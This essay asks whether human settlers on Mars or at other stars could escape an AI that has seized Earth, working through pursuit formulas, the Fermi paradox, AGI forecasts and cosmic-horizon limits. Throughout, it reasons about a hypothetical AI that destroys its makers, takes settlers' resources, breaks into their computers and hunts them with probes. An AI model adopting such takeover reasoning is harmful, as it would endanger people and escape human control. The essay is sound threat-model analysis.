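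Such impatience would still allow considerable expansion. Suppose the AI values energy in proportion to its amount, and the 15-tonne probe leads to a swarm around another star like the Sun. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the launch would be worthwhile if the swarm were finished within about 600 years. Freitas's heavy factory would be too slow, because it would take centuries to make its first copy and much longer to build a swarm. Mars is so close that its resources would lose only a few per cent of their value during the trip, so an impatient AI might take everything the Martian settlers had even if it left other stars alone.

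### Copies that become rivals

An AI that sent a copy of itself to another star could not supervise it closely. Sending a question to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and receiving an answer would take at least 8.4 years, and the copy's goals or interests might diverge from the original's in the meantime. An article in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonising the universe could raise the chance of human annihilation. A cautious AI could apply similar reasoning to its own colonies.

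The AI could also reduce the danger of its copies becoming rivals. Bostrom expects most AIs to guard their final goals against change, because an AI whose goals had changed would no longer pursue the old ones. Probes could carry exact copies of those goals, protected by the same error correction as their building plans. An exact copy could still become a rival if its goal was selfish. For example, two copies that each wanted to maximise their own computing power would have reason to fight, even though their instructions were identical.

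Rivalry might not end expansion once it has begun. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) points out that an AI concerned only with its home would gain nothing from colonies too far away to ever signal back. But Olson argues that if each colony finds its own value in settling the next galaxy, expansion can continue no matter how much the colonists' goals drift.

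Fear of rivals might therefore protect settlers around other stars, if it prevented the first launch. It would do little to protect settlers on Mars, because radio signals from Earth arrive there in 3 to 22 minutes. Even for an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person, a 20-minute delay would be equivalent to a human waiting two weeks, and governments have held empires together with much slower messages.

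### Enough resources at home

The solar system could occupy an AI for a long time, and the AI might prefer to build better computers near home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) discusses two proposals of this kind. In the transcension hypothesis, advanced civilisations turn inwards to ever denser and more efficient computing. In the aestivation hypothesis, they wait for the distant future, when a colder universe will let them do more computing with the same energy.

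In Hanson's model, expanders also have a reason to delay. In two of the cases he analyses, colonists should launch no seeds until growth at home has slowed. Suppose an AI can double its industry every year at home, while a probe to another star would return nothing for a century. Material invested at home would double a hundred times in that century if there were room for it to grow, so the AI would do better to wait until it approached the limits of growth around its own star.

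Starting from humanity's present energy use, an AI would take about 44 years to reach the Sun's entire output if its industry doubled every year, or 440 if it doubled every ten. Settlers who had already left for another star would have that long before the AI needed more resources, but the delay wouldn't help settlers on Mars, because the AI would be using up the solar system around them.

### Settlers as a reason to leave home

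An AI might also pursue settlers because, as Bostrom notes, people are possible threats as well as physical resources. A surviving colony could send weapons or build another AI with different goals. The other AI might be the more serious threat, since it would be the first AI's equal.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe a similar problem for any dominant group whose members might want to escape. The group could best stop them by reaching every possible refuge first, so it might fill most of the universe with "police probes" even if it had no other use for the territory. By the same logic, people fleeing an AI could give it a reason to expand that it would not otherwise have.

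*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) is more hopeful. It argues that an AI would probably regard biological beings as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study them. But the paper limits this prediction to beings unrelated to the AI, and settlers from Earth would belong to the species that built it and could build another. An AI might still leave them alone if the threat were too small to justify the effort and risk of attacking them.

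### Quiet expansion

The astronomer Sergei Popov argued in May 2026 that AI could make civilisations less likely to expand. In Ivliev's summary, Popov argues that as societies become too complex for people to manage, they will leave more of their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI will see little point in spreading through the galaxy if people want to do so mainly for prestige or romance.

Ivliev agrees that an AI might reject an interstellar empire, but argues that it would still want backups. Ivliev imagines a civilisation that launches one ten-kilogram probe a year for 10,000 years at 1 per cent of light speed, enough to reach most of the stars within 100 light-years. Each probe would have about as much kinetic energy as humanity uses in two seconds. If each built two or three successors, there could be a million to a billion probes within a few million years. They would be hard to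 detect because they would use little energy, stay dormant for long periods and seldom send messages.

The decision comes down to a simple condition:

pV > c

Here p is the chance, per billion years, that a disaster in one place would destroy a civilisation without backups. V is the value the civilisation places on its own survival, and c is the share of its energy budget that the backups would use. Since c is extremely small, Ivliev concludes that even a small risk of disaster makes expansion rational.

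The condition omits the chance that a backup will turn against the original. If that chance is q over the same period, the condition becomes

pV > c + qV

When c is negligible, this means that p must be greater than q, so an AI would send copies only if it considered local disaster a greater risk than the copies. Ivliev expects the AI to keep q low by limiting how often the probes could reproduce and by inspecting them, although inspections would be slow over many light-years.

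Ivliev also says that expansion would not require complete self-replication. This is doubtful for the larger numbers of probes. A population that grew from 10,000 probes to a billion would need 100,000 times as many chips, and it could not keep importing them from home. The claim is much more plausible for a few thousand backups, because the original civilisation could build every one.

An AI that expanded quietly and wanted only archives and observatories might leave most of a star system untouched. But human settlers would probably get no warning that its probes had arrived, and a dormant probe that could build a few machines might later receive instructions to build many more.

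### What a sky full of expanders would look like

If expansion takes as few resources and is as useful as these writers think, other civilisations or their AIs should already have done it. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where they all were, and the conflict between that expectation and the lack of any sign of them is known as the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg made the paradox stronger by counting the galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now.

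| Launch date | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

If a fraction f of the 2.57 million galaxies each produced an expander two billion years ago, and their probes set out at half the speed of light, the chance that none reached us is about exp(−2,570,000 × f). For that chance to be at least 50 per cent, no more than about one galaxy in 3.7 million can have produced an expander.

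Telescopes have found no sign of large-scale expansion either. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) describes a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. Nearer to Earth, Hanson cites a survey of 230 Sun-like stars in which matter around each star intercepted less than 1 per cent of its light.

### Why nobody seems to be there

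The simplest explanation is that technological life is very rare. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox arises because people multiply best guesses and forget how uncertain each one is. In their illustration, life has to pass nine hurdles, and the chance of passing each could be anything from zero to 0.2. If every chance is 0.1, the midpoint, one star in a billion produces a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44. When the nine chances instead vary across their whole range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time.

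Using their own estimates of the scientific uncertainties, Sandberg and colleagues start with a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. This rises to between 53 and 99.6 per cent when they account for the absence of visible aliens, depending on which observations they include. For the observable universe, the chance rises from 38 per cent to between 39 and 85 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life, so they conclude that the absence of visible aliens is very weak evidence about whether we will soon die out or whether interstellar travel is possible. It is therefore also weak evidence about what an AI from Earth would do.

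Interstellar expansion may also be too hard. Problems with dust, braking or self-replication might make every attempt fail, but Armstrong and Sandberg note that the obstacle would have to stop every technology that any species ever invented. A barrier that stopped an AI's probes would probably also stop the settlers' much larger ships, confining the settlers to the solar system with the AI.

Perhaps civilisations and their AIs could expand but choose not to. This explanation works only if nearly all of them make the same choice. If 1,000 civilisations each had an independent 99 per cent chance of staying home, the chance that all would stay is about 1 in 23,000. Ivliev makes the same objection to Popov, arguing that a single old civilisation that wanted backups could have seeded a large region. Ivliev thinks it more likely that no old civilisation near us ever developed automated space industry.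 However, quiet probes could already be in the solar system, because nobody has searched it thoroughly for small, inactive objects.

Finally, expanders may exist but not yet be visible to us. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations like ours from appearing there. Even if such civilisations are large enough to fill much of our sky, we may not see them yet, because the light from a fast expander arrives only shortly before the expander does. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, if one set out from a billion light-years away at half the speed of light, we could see it for a billion years before it arrived. At 90 per cent of light speed, we would have only about 110 million years. If fast expanders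 exist, we therefore probably see an empty sky because their light has not yet reached us.

The model could also explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. If intelligent life requires n unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all grows as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet habitable for ten times as long as the Earth would have a million times the chance, so most civilisations should arise around long-lived stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that we are early because grabby civilisations will by then have taken the space where later ones could arise. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

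Those figures assume that our date of origin is typical of civilisations that become grabby. Our early appearance is also no longer puzzling if planets around small, long-lived stars are unsuitable for advanced life. Even if the model is right, the nearest expanders are too far away to affect a pursuit from Earth. But under the model, an empty sky need not mean that advanced civilisations or their AIs choose not to expand.

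### AI as an explanation of the silence

Some people think AI explains why we have seen no sign of alien civilisations. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that advanced AI may be the "great filter", Hanson's term for whatever prevents most matter from ever producing a lasting, expanding civilisation. If AI usually destroys its makers soon after they invent it, few civilisations would survive long enough for us to notice them.

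The destruction of alien civilizations by their own AIs cannot explain why astronomers see no signs of them if the AIs then expand. Astronomers would have just as much to see, because a swarm of collectors around a star absorbs its light and gives off infrared heat whether living beings or machines built it. An AI from another galaxy could also have reached Earth before humans evolved.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar argument by Miller and Felton. They reason that if earlier civilisations had repeatedly tried to build a friendly AI and lost control of it, we might see traces. The lack of any suggests that this has not happened. They also mention that earlier civilisations may have found the project too difficult or dangerous to try.

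For AI to be the filter, it would have to destroy its makers and then either perish, stay near home or expand too quietly for us to notice. It would have to do this almost every time. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1 per cent would still leave most of the paradox unexplained. Armstrong and Sandberg add that the destruction would have to come before the first probes left, which might be as little as a few decades after dangerous technologies were invented.

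The belief that AI is the Great Filter is hard to reconcile with the fear that it would follow settlers to other stars. An AI that killed its makers and never left its star system would explain why we see no signs of other civilizations, but settlers around another star would be safe from it.

The absence of visible alien civilisations gives some reason to doubt that AIs expand, but how much depends on how common other civilisations are. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, somebody gives an 80 per cent chance that AIs generally expand and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that civilisations are common. If common expanders would certainly be visible, an empty sky lowers the estimate that AIs expand from 80 to 67 per cent. Somebody who began 90 per cent sure that civilisations were common would lower that estimate to 29 per cent. Both reductions would be smaller if fast or quiet expanders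 could escape notice.

None of this evidence suggests that settlers on Mars would be safe. Armstrong and Sandberg think we would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy. Millions of AIs could each have taken over every planet around their own star and then stopped, and the sky would look much as it does now.

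## How much time distance buys

If an AI controls the Earth and is able and willing to pursue people who have left, distance protects them only by delaying its arrival. The delay is minutes or months for Mars and decades for the nearest stars, and how much it helps depends on how each side uses the time.

### Signals and ships to Mars

At their closest, Mars and Earth are 54.6 million kilometres apart, and a radio signal takes about three minutes to cross. At their farthest, it takes a little over 22 minutes, according to New Space Economy. Musk says the trip to Mars by spacecraft takes six months and that the planets line up for it only every 26 months, as quoted in *Elon Musk Postpones Mars Plans in Favor of Building “Moon City”* (Schneid, 2026). With rockets like today's, an AI that had just missed a launch window would need 32 months to land anything on Mars. But the windows exist to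 save fuel, so a more powerful ship could ignore them. At an average of 100 kilometres a second, it would arrive in six to 46 days.

A settlement would depend on networked computers for its air, water and power, and its people would probably want software, designs and medical advice from Earth. An AI on Earth could try to break into any machine that accepts instructions from Earth, without sending a ship. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, illustrates how much harm a shared weakness can do with the example of two robots that repair each other. The danger is that both will be out of action at the same time. If their failures are independent, cutting the repair time from 48 hours to six makes this eight times rarer. If a shared fault, such as one in their software, also disables both about once in a thousand years, the faster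 repairs reduce the danger by a factor of only 1.36. Two planets that ran the same software would have the same problem.

The signal delay makes it hard to operate machines on Mars from Earth. When the Perseverance rover landed in 2021, signals took 11 minutes each way, so the rover had to land itself. By a rule of thumb in Turyshev's study, a remote operator can steady a motion only if it takes at least eight times the round-trip delay to repeat. For Mars, that is about 49 minutes when the planet is closest to Earth. An AI on Earth would therefore have to send a program that could act by itself on the settlers' computers. Those computers might well be powerful enough to run it, because the settlers would also need to handle emergencies without waiting for help from Earth.

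### The pursuit formula

Between the stars, a ship's head start is the time between its departure and the launch of whatever pursues it. Suppose settlers leave the solar system at speed u, and a pursuer leaves T years later at a higher speed v. After t years the settlers have travelled a distance ut. The pursuer has been flying for only t − T years, so it has travelled v(t − T). It draws level when

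ut = v(t − T)

Solving for t gives

t = vT ÷ (v − u)

Suppose the settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, about 1,800 times as fast as Voyager 1. If the pursuer leaves 50 years later at half the speed of light, it catches them 62.5 years after they left, 6.25 light-years out.

If they settle at Proxima Centauri instead, about 4.25 light-years away, they arrive after 42.5 years, before the pursuer has left. The pursuer crosses in 8.5 years and arrives in year 58.5, 16 years after the settlers. These figures are in Earth time and leave out the time both ships need to speed up and slow down. Clocks on the settlers' ship would fall about four months behind Earth's over 62.5 years.

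With speeds measured as fractions of light speed, the settlers' time at a destination D light-years away is

T + D/v − D/u

In the example, each extra light-year delays the pursuer's arrival by two years but adds ten years to the settlers' trip, so they have eight fewer years to prepare. If they aimed for a star 8.5 light-years away, the pursuer would pass them on the way.

In every row of the table, the settlers travel at 0.1c and have a 50-year head start. The last column shows how much warning the settlers at Proxima would have between seeing the pursuer leave and its arrival, if their telescopes could detect the launch at all.

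| Pursuer's speed | Time to catch a ship that keeps going | Settlers' time at Proxima | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12c | 300 years | 43 years | 31 years |
| 0.2c | 100 years | 29 years | 17 years |
| 0.5c | 62.5 years | 16 years | 4 years |
| 0.8c | 57 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| 0.99c | 56 years | 12 years | 16 days |

The pursuer's speed therefore matters more than the settlers' distance, at least up to about half the speed of light. Beyond that, extra speed gets the pursuer there only a few years sooner, but it removes nearly all of the settlers' warning. A radio signal, the limiting case, sent in year 50 would reach Proxima in year 54.25, four years ahead of the ship travelling at 0.5c and with no warning.

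The head start, T, matters most against a fast pursuer, since each extra year of it gives the settlers another year at their destination, however fast either side travels.

### Why a later ship is usually faster

The pursuer also benefits from engineering advances made after the settlers leave. Planners of interstellar probes have long worried about a version of this problem. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) describes the postulate that any probe will be beaten to its destination by a later one with more modern equipment, but adds that this must eventually stop being true.

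*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller 2017) calculates when a faster ship that leaves later would overtake an earlier one. From an 1804 steam locomotive to Voyager 1, the top speed of vehicles doubled about every 15 years. If settlers left for Proxima at 0.1c and that trend continued, a ship that left about 15 years later would travel nearly twice as fast and arrive six years before them. A pursuer that waited 50 years could travel at about 0.75c, a figure that accounts for the growing energy needed near the speed of light. To reach these speeds, an AI would only need to improve vehicles as quickly as human engineers have since 1804.

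On the same trend, waiting stops being worthwhile once a trip takes less than about 22 years. For Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, Heller puts the critical speed at 19.6 per cent of light speed. Settlers who could travel that fast would arrive before any later ship on the trend. But technology can jump ahead of the trend. Heller's main example is Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to use lasers to push tiny sails to 20 per cent of light speed, about 150 years earlier than the trend predicts. Such a jump would favour the pursuer, because a ten-gram sail is much easier to accelerate than a ship full of people.

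### What settlers could do with the time

A delay is most valuable if the danger might pass without the settlers doing anything. The AI could run out of a part it was unable to make, fight another AI or lose to survivors on Earth. If such events had a 1 per cent chance of stopping it each year, the six months of a trip to Mars would add only about half a percentage point to the settlers' chances. If the AI took over as interstellar settlers left and needed 50 years to launch a pursuer, it would have a 39 per cent chance of being stopped before the launch. A breakdown after the launch would help much less, since the probe would carry its own instructions.

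Settlers could also use the time to build defences or a trustworthy AI. Sixteen years is about as long as DeepMind has existed, so settlers who arrived with good computers could make real progress. They might also know what had gone wrong on Earth. But they would have far fewer researchers than the civilisation that had failed, and the deadline would tempt them to use an AI before they had good reason to trust it.

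Meanwhile the pursuer's industry might be growing faster than theirs. If it starts M times as large as the settlers' industry, doubles every a years and theirs doubles every b years, then after L years it is larger by a factor of

M × 2^(L/a − L/b)

If the AI's industry doubles every year and the settlers' every four years, the ratio of its industry to theirs grows about 4,000-fold in 16 years. If both double at the same rate, the ratio stays the same. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger at Proxima, because the AI can use only what it has shipped or built there. But a larger industry at home would still let it send more probes with better designs.

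An AI that was still improving itself could gain a lot from even a short delay. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil describes a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research until ten years of progress take about six months. If that happened, an AI could launch a ship to Mars and become ten years more advanced during the roughly six-month trip. Erdil thinks there is only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of such a loop within three years.

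Extra time before the pursuer arrives helps the settlers only if they can survive that long without imports. Turyshev's calculations for a settlement of 1,000 people imply that it would need about 1,500 tonnes of replacement equipment a year just to maintain what it had. If it could make 80 per cent of this itself, it would fall short by 300 tonnes a year, and a usable stock of 5,000 tonnes would last between 16 and 17 years. In practice the settlement would fail as soon as it ran out of any one indispensable item, which could happen sooner.

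### Highly capable AI or an independent settlement first?

These delays can help only after settlers have left Earth and learned to live without it. Current forecasts suggest that highly capable AI will come first. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, sees a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. By this he means an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

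Patel reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side in a discussion with Erdil, puts that chance above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027.

No one has a comparably precise date for a settlement that could survive without Earth. Turyshev thinks that, with sustained investment, habitats that can recover from breakdowns and pilot plants that use local resources are credible aims for the next 10 to 20 years. An industry that could renew most of its own equipment would take decades more. Turyshev says that the completion of an independent population "cannot yet be dated", partly because the effects of low gravity on pregnancy and childhood are still unknown. In one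 experiment, the lowest gravity that preserved certain measures of muscle function in mice was 67 per cent of Earth's, well above the gravity of Mars.

| Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | 50 per cent chance by 2028 |
| Full AGI (Legg) | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Full automation (Erdil) | Median of 2040 |
| City on the Moon (Musk) | Possibly before 2036 |
| City on Mars (Musk) | 2046 or later |
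| Habitats and resource pilots (Turyshev) | 2036 to 2046 |
| Independent population (Turyshev) | No date |

Other estimates are no more encouraging. In November 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave humans a 40 per cent chance of having a sustainable off-world presence by 2100, down from 58 per cent in September 2024 (Pshyeah, 2018). The philosopher Ben Bramble, on a panel with Banks and Gorman, called a truly self-sustaining colony on Mars "centuries away" and argued that humanity would have to solve the threats facing Earth anyway to survive that long.

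Musk's lunar city is the only settlement that comes before Erdil's median, but the Moon offers the least delay of any settlement. Signals reach it in 1.3 seconds and ships in about two days. Folk (2026) reports in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* that in July 2026 Musk spoke of taking tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years. He conceded that the number was outrageous, since only about a dozen people had ever been there. Even a base that large might still depend on Earth.

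Mars forecasts have also tended to be too optimistic, while AI forecasts have tended to underestimate progress. In 2016 Musk expected the first people to travel to Mars in 2024, and by March 2025 he thought 2031 the likeliest year for a landing, according to Schneid. Over those nine years, the predicted wait shrank only from about eight years to about six. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored AI forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic.

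Even if AI arrives on these dates, a catastrophe might come later or never. A system that can do office work or research might remain under human control, and one that escaped might still need years to build the industry to pursue people into space. Capable AI could also speed up settlement by designing habitats and running factories. But a colony that needs advanced AI to build it cannot be ready before that AI exists, so it could protect people only if the loss of control came after the colony was ready.

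### Settlement as a partial remedy

Before most of these forecasts were made, Michael Garrett argued in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that a species is likely to develop superintelligent AI before it has a lasting presence on several planets. AI can improve with few physical constraints, whereas spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the harshness of space. Garrett thought AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining multiplanetary civilisation might take many decades or even centuries.

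If every civilisation faced the same race, most might last only 100 to 200 years after they began sending radio signals. Garrett combines this lifetime with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations that we could in principle hear. With optimistic figures for the spread of life and intelligence, the equation reduces to

N = 0.01 × L

Here L is the average lifetime in years and N is the number of such civilisations in the galaxy at one time. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is one or two, which would fit the lack of detected signals. But biologists often suggest that life and intelligence arise far less often than this assumes, which would explain the lack of signals without AI.

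Garrett treats settlement as a partial remedy because people on one planet might survive a disaster on another, survivors could learn from what went wrong, and isolated outposts could test advanced AI without endangering everyone. The chance of surviving on another planet depends on the kind of AI disaster. Garrett fears that automated weapons could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroyed both people and machines. An independent settlement on Mars would probably survive such a war and have time to learn from it, but it would have much less chance against a superintelligence that outlived its makers. Garrett notes that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space travel, which weakens the case for settlement as a refuge from one.

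The proposed test sites have a similar weakness. A laboratory on Mars is isolated only if nothing dangerous can leave by radio, yet its researchers would have to send their results home. If they reported only whether a test had passed, they would reveal little about how to make the AI safe. If they sent the AI itself or its designs, they would be relying on their own judgement that it was harmless. The experiments would also endanger anyone living on Mars. On Garrett's timetable, no such outpost would exist in time to test the first superintelligence.

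Garrett therefore calls for regulating AI as well as settling space, but doubts that regulation will be easy, or even possible, because countries have different interests and research is spread around the world. Regulation could still help settlers. Under the pursuit formula, if it delayed a dangerous AI by one year without delaying their departure, it would add a year to their head start, twice as long as a ship takes to reach Mars.

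## Whether the cosmic horizon offers permanent escape

The expansion of the universe could permanently prevent an AI from reaching settlers it set out after, but only if they had travelled far beyond the Milky Way and its neighbours. Within the galaxy, distance delays a pursuer by decades or centuries.

### Measuring distance in an expanding universe

Beyond our immediate neighbourhood, galaxies are moving away from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Cosmologists attribute this to the stretching of the space in between, which they describe with the scale factor, a(t). This is any large distance at time t divided by the same distance today. The scale factor was close to zero at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and is 1 now. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, a "dark energy" of constant density fills space and makes the expansion accelerate. On that model,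 a(t) will reach 2 in about 11 billion years, and distances will eventually double every 12 billion years.

Dividing a distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which hardly changes as space expands. A galaxy 10 billion light-years away today will be 20 billion light-years away when the scale factor, a(t), is 2, but its comoving distance will still be 10 billion light-years.

A ray of light covers one light-year of comoving distance this year. When a(t) is 2 it will cover only half a light-year in a year, and when a(t) is 1,000 it will cover a thousandth. Adding up all these contributions, from now until the end of time, gives the farthest that anything leaving today could ever get:

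R = ∫ c dt ÷ a(t)

Because the universe's expansion eventually becomes exponential, light leaving us today can only reach galaxies that are now within a finite distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at about 16.5 billion light-years. Cosmologists call this boundary the cosmic event horizon, and Ord calls the region inside it the affectable universe. It contains some 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe. About three more become unreachable every year, as the region loses only one part in five billion of its volume.

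### Why the Hubble radius is not the limit

Many accounts, including some by professional astronomers, put the limit at the Hubble radius instead. This is the distance, about 14.4 billion light-years, at which galaxies recede at the speed of light. Galaxies beyond it would all be out of reach only if space kept stretching at today's percentage rate.

Suppose somebody points a laser at a galaxy 15 billion light-years away. At first the gap between the light and the galaxy widens by about four light-years per century. But the rate at which space expands, now about 7 per cent per billion years, is falling towards 6 per cent. (Galaxies still speed up, because a slightly smaller percentage of a much larger distance is a higher speed.) As the percentage falls, the Hubble radius, which is the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light, grows. It now grows by about 46 light-years per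 century, and after roughly 1.5 billion years it exceeds the gap. From then on, the light gains on the galaxy.

The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) describes the Hubble sphere as "not strictly a horizon". It places the event horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, which means that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image are already beyond it. People fleeing an AI could be killed if they mistook the Hubble sphere for the event horizon. If they stopped 15 billion light-years away, an AI on Earth would have about 1.6 billion years from today to send a signal that would eventually reach them.

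### Why no settlement in the Milky Way can use the horizon

The expansion of space does not separate objects that gravity holds together. Gravity binds the Milky Way to the other galaxies of the Local Group, which has 55 members, including Andromeda. According to Ord, the Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged by the time the universe is 150 billion years old, and all the group's smaller galaxies will have joined them by about 450 billion. The cosmic horizon will therefore never protect a settlement on Mars, at Proxima Centauri or in Andromeda.

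The nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group is NGC 300, which Olson places about six million light-years away. An AI in the Milky Way could still reach settlers there for well over 100 billion years. When the universe is about 150 billion years old, space will be expanding so fast that even light cannot cross from one group of galaxies to the next. Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. If the AI's probes could travel at only 2 per cent of light speed, the Local Group would be cut off sooner, in about 80 billion years.

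### How far a ship could get

A ship coasting between galaxies gradually slows relative to the galaxies it passes, because the expansion of the universe reduces its momentum. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far coasting probes could ever travel. The table compares their results, converted to light-years, with the reach of a ship that somehow kept up its launch speed.

| Launch speed | Coasting reach | Reach at constant speed | Bright galaxies within coasting reach |
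|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light-years | 8.3 billion light-years | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 13.2 billion | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 16.3 billion | 4.1 billion |

The coasting figures use somewhat older measurements of the expansion, but this explains only a small part of the difference between the columns. At half the speed of light, coasting cuts a ship's range by about half. To avoid this loss, the ship would have to keep firing its engine, or stop at many galaxies and accelerate again from each. Ord thinks that a ship making enough stops could average close to its top speed, since it would spend far longer travelling between galaxies than speeding up and slowing down.

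A probe aimed near the limit of its range has little speed left when it arrives, so it needs hardly any fuel for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest sending one-kilogram probes without braking rockets to the most distant galaxies. Saving fuel this way would help an AI at least as much as it would help settlers, whose ships would be far heavier and whose passengers would have to survive for billions of years.

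### The head start that escape requires

To escape for good, settlers must reach a galaxy that their pursuer can never reach. Olson's model of an expanding civilisation can be used to calculate when this is possible. It treats a ship's speed as constant relative to the galaxies around it, so a ship at half the speed of light always covers half the comoving distance that light would in the same time. Olson does not consider a chase, so the condition below is a new calculation from the model, not a published result.

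Let the settlers leave now at speed u and the pursuer leave later at speed v, both as fractions of the speed of light. Let h be the comoving distance that light covers during the head start. By the end of time the settlers can get as far as uR. The pursuer has missed the first part of light's journey, so it can get only as far as v(R − h). Some galaxies are open to the settlers and closed to the pursuer if

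uR > v(R − h)

which rearranges to

h > R(1 − u/v)

For head starts of up to a few hundred million years, h in light-years nearly equals the head start in years. Without cosmic expansion, R would be infinite and a slower ship could never satisfy the condition. This agrees with the pursuit formula for nearby stars, in which a faster pursuer always catches a ship that keeps going.

| Settlers' speed | Pursuer's speed | Head start needed |
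|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.5c | 28 billion years |
| 0.5c | 0.99c | 12 billion years |
| 0.9c | 0.99c | 1.6 billion years |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 150 million years |
| 0.999c | 0.9999c | 15 million years |

Even settlers travelling at 99 per cent of light speed would need a head start of 150 million years to escape a pursuing AI permanently. If the danger could follow as a radio signal, they would need 166 million years.

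To escape a signal sent just 50 years after they left, settlers would have to travel at a speed within about three parts in a billion of the speed of light. Accelerating one tonne to that speed would take as much energy as humanity now uses in 1,800 years. Stopping it with the antimatter rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would require a starting mass about 60 million times the payload. The ship would also have to maintain its speed throughout the journey, because if it coasted, it would lose far more than its 50-light-year lead.

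### When neither side is faster

No ship can exceed the speed of light, so with mature technology both sides might travel at nearly the same speed, just below that limit. The condition then becomes h > 0, so any head start leaves some galaxies that only the settlers can reach.

Settlers with a 100-year head start could reach some galaxies that their pursuer could not. These galaxies lie in a shell 100 light-years thick at the outer edge of the affectable universe. Three galaxies cross the horizon each year, so the shell contains about 300. The settlers would take about 330 billion years to reach the nearest one, and the pursuer could follow them to every galaxy on the way.

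| Head start | Galaxies only the settlers can reach | Time until they reach the nearest one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 300 | 330 billion years |
| 10,000 years | 30,000 | 250 billion years |
| 1 million years | 3 million | 170 billion years |
| 100 million years | 300 million | 90 billion years |

Even if the settlers stopped earlier, the expansion of the universe would lengthen their lead over a pursuer. If they stopped at a galaxy that is now 10 billion light-years away, they would arrive in about 16 billion years, and a pursuer that left 100 years after them would arrive about 270 years after them. Their lead would grow to a million years only if they kept going for nearly 160 billion years.

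All of this depends on the settlers and their pursuer travelling at almost exactly the same speed. Over such a distance, a pursuer could cancel a 100-year head start by being six parts in a billion faster, which near the speed of light is less than two metres a second. Later ships tend to be faster, so settlers could hardly count on matching a pursuer's speed.

### How much of its territory one AI could control

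An AI that expanded on this scale would have difficulty keeping in touch with itself. Olson treats R as a budget of comoving distance, which both travel and messages use up. If a civilisation expands at speed v, the farthest colony that can exchange n messages with home, one after another, lies at

Rₙ = vR ÷ (1 + vn)

A colony beyond R₁ can never tell home that it exists. If the civilisation expands faster than about 26 per cent of light speed, more than half of its final volume lies beyond R₁. Close to light speed, that share rises to seven-eighths, and colonies in only one twenty-seventh of the volume can report home and receive an answer.

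Nearer colonies could exchange more messages with the Milky Way, but cosmic expansion would eventually cut them off too. The limit is about 2,770 successive messages for a colony in NGC 300 and about 70 for one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away.

No single AI could therefore govern most of what it settled at high speed. It would have to set its colonies' goals before they left and rely on those goals not changing. This limit would do little to protect settlers from a pursuing probe, which would carry its instructions on board and need no new ones.

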